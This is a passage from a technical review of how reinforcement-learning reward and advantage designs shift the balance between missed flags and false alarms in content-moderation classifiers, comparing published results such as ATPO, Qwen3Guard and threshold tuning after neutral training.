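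Results for the other labels changed too. Recall on sexual content fell from 94% to 78%, a loss of 31 correct flags, although its target hadn't changed. Across all six labels, the model meant to catch more extremism found 12 fewer correct labels, and its micro F1 fell from 77.4 to 67.3. Yang and colleagues describe the untargeted labels as broadly balanced, which is true of harassment and illegal activities, but for sexual content the ratio of misses to false alarms rose from 0.34 to 2.1. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell whether the new targets or chance caused this.

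### Other ways to penalise errors unequally

Other recent training methods use a fixed preference for recall. *LongRLVR* (2026) trains models to select evidence from long documents and rewards them with an F-beta score, a version of F1 that lets the designer favour recall. The paper's example setting, F2, weighs a miss four times as much as a false alarm and is the same as a Tversky reward with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses the same family of scores for written answers, where recall means covering the required points and precision means leaving out unnecessary or false ones. Neither method adjusts its weights towards a target ratio or concerns moderation.

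A simpler design sets a separate penalty for each type of error. *SA-DRL* (2026), a system for detecting ransomware, subtracts 2 for a miss and 0.5 for a false alarm. The penalty for a miss is four times as large, but the incentive to avoid misses is only about twice as strong, because the model also loses the reward for a correct answer when it makes either error. If that reward is 1, a miss scores 3 less than a correct answer and a false alarm scores 1.5 less.

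Such penalties would have no effect in standard GRPO on a single yes-or-no label. All eight answers in a group are about the same post, so if the post is hateful, the only possible error is a miss. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the size of the penalty. The Tversky reward avoids this problem only because an answer with several labels can be partly right.

#### Correcting the advantage instead of the reward

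Su, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, encountered this cancellation while training models to mark unsupported passages in AI-written text. They used F1 as the reward and gave an empty answer the full score when a text had no unsupported passages. An empty answer is easy to produce and marking exactly the right passage is hard, so GRPO made the models increasingly likely to mark nothing. Precision stayed high while recall declined. This shows that training itself can create conservative prediction, even with a reward that looks balanced.

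Su and colleagues halved the advantages for all texts without errors, after GRPO's normalisation. Lowering the reward for correct empty answers wouldn't have helped, because the normalisation would have cancelled the change. With a 7B model, average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%, and F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9. The effect is modest, but the method needs only one extra number. A moderation team could try the same correction on harmless posts, even when each post gets a single yes-or-no label, where unequal rewards don't work.

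#### Changing the examples or adding a middle label

The share of harmless examples in the training data also shifts the balance between errors. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes this effect in a family of text safety models. Training with twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, rather than equal numbers, made a model change its label for some borderline texts from unsafe to safe.

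The finished models have a third label, "controversial", for texts whose status depends on the policy. An operator can count these as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode) without retraining. On the Aegis prompts, the 8B model had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On the ToxicChat prompts, it had 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. This method gives an operator only two settings, but ATPO needs a new training run for each setting.

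#### Training neutrally and choosing the balance afterwards

It may also be better to weight errors equally during training and adjust the model's predictions afterwards. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and scored them with a miss counting 99 times as much as a false alarm. Models trained with that weighting scored worse than models trained with equal weights and adjusted afterwards. This held in every run and at every stage of training, and a second test on everyday images gave the same overall result.

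Autor and colleagues explain this by separating how a classifier learns to tell cases apart from how it chooses an answer. Heavy weights correctly push it to answer "pneumonia" when in doubt. But if it will give that answer for almost any doubtful X-ray, training rewards it little for learning to distinguish doubtful cases. The drop in sensitivity on extremism under ATPO fits this explanation, but one training run is weak support, and image classifiers trained on probabilities learn differently from models trained with GRPO.

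In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta take the neutral approach. They give correct answers the same reward whether the model avoids a miss or a false alarm, then choose a threshold on separate labelled data. They also reward the right output format, reasoning of suitable length, and reasoning that follows the policy, as assessed by a judge model or with human annotations. On one task, adding the length and reasoning rewards raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall from 49% to 69% and its precision from 46% to 54%. The recall gain is fairly clear, but the precision estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error. Better reasoning may therefore reduce misses without increasing false alarms.

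Choosing a threshold after training works only if the scores are informative. Moving the threshold barely changed the answers of Yang and colleagues' fixed-reward model, whose scores crowded near 0 and 1. Liu, Lu and colleagues saw the same crowding. One remedy was to have the model make a first decision, answer specific questions about the evidence, and then decide again. On one task, this raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59%. On another task, averaging scores over several sampled lines of reasoning added at most five percentage points.

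These remedies allow a stricter test of ATPO than a single threshold applied to one line of reasoning. Researchers could train a model with equal weights, use the remedies to make its scores more informative, and choose a threshold for each label using separate videos. If that model matched ATPO's recall on extremism with fewer than 262 false alarms, an operator could change the balance between errors without retraining the model whenever its policy changed.
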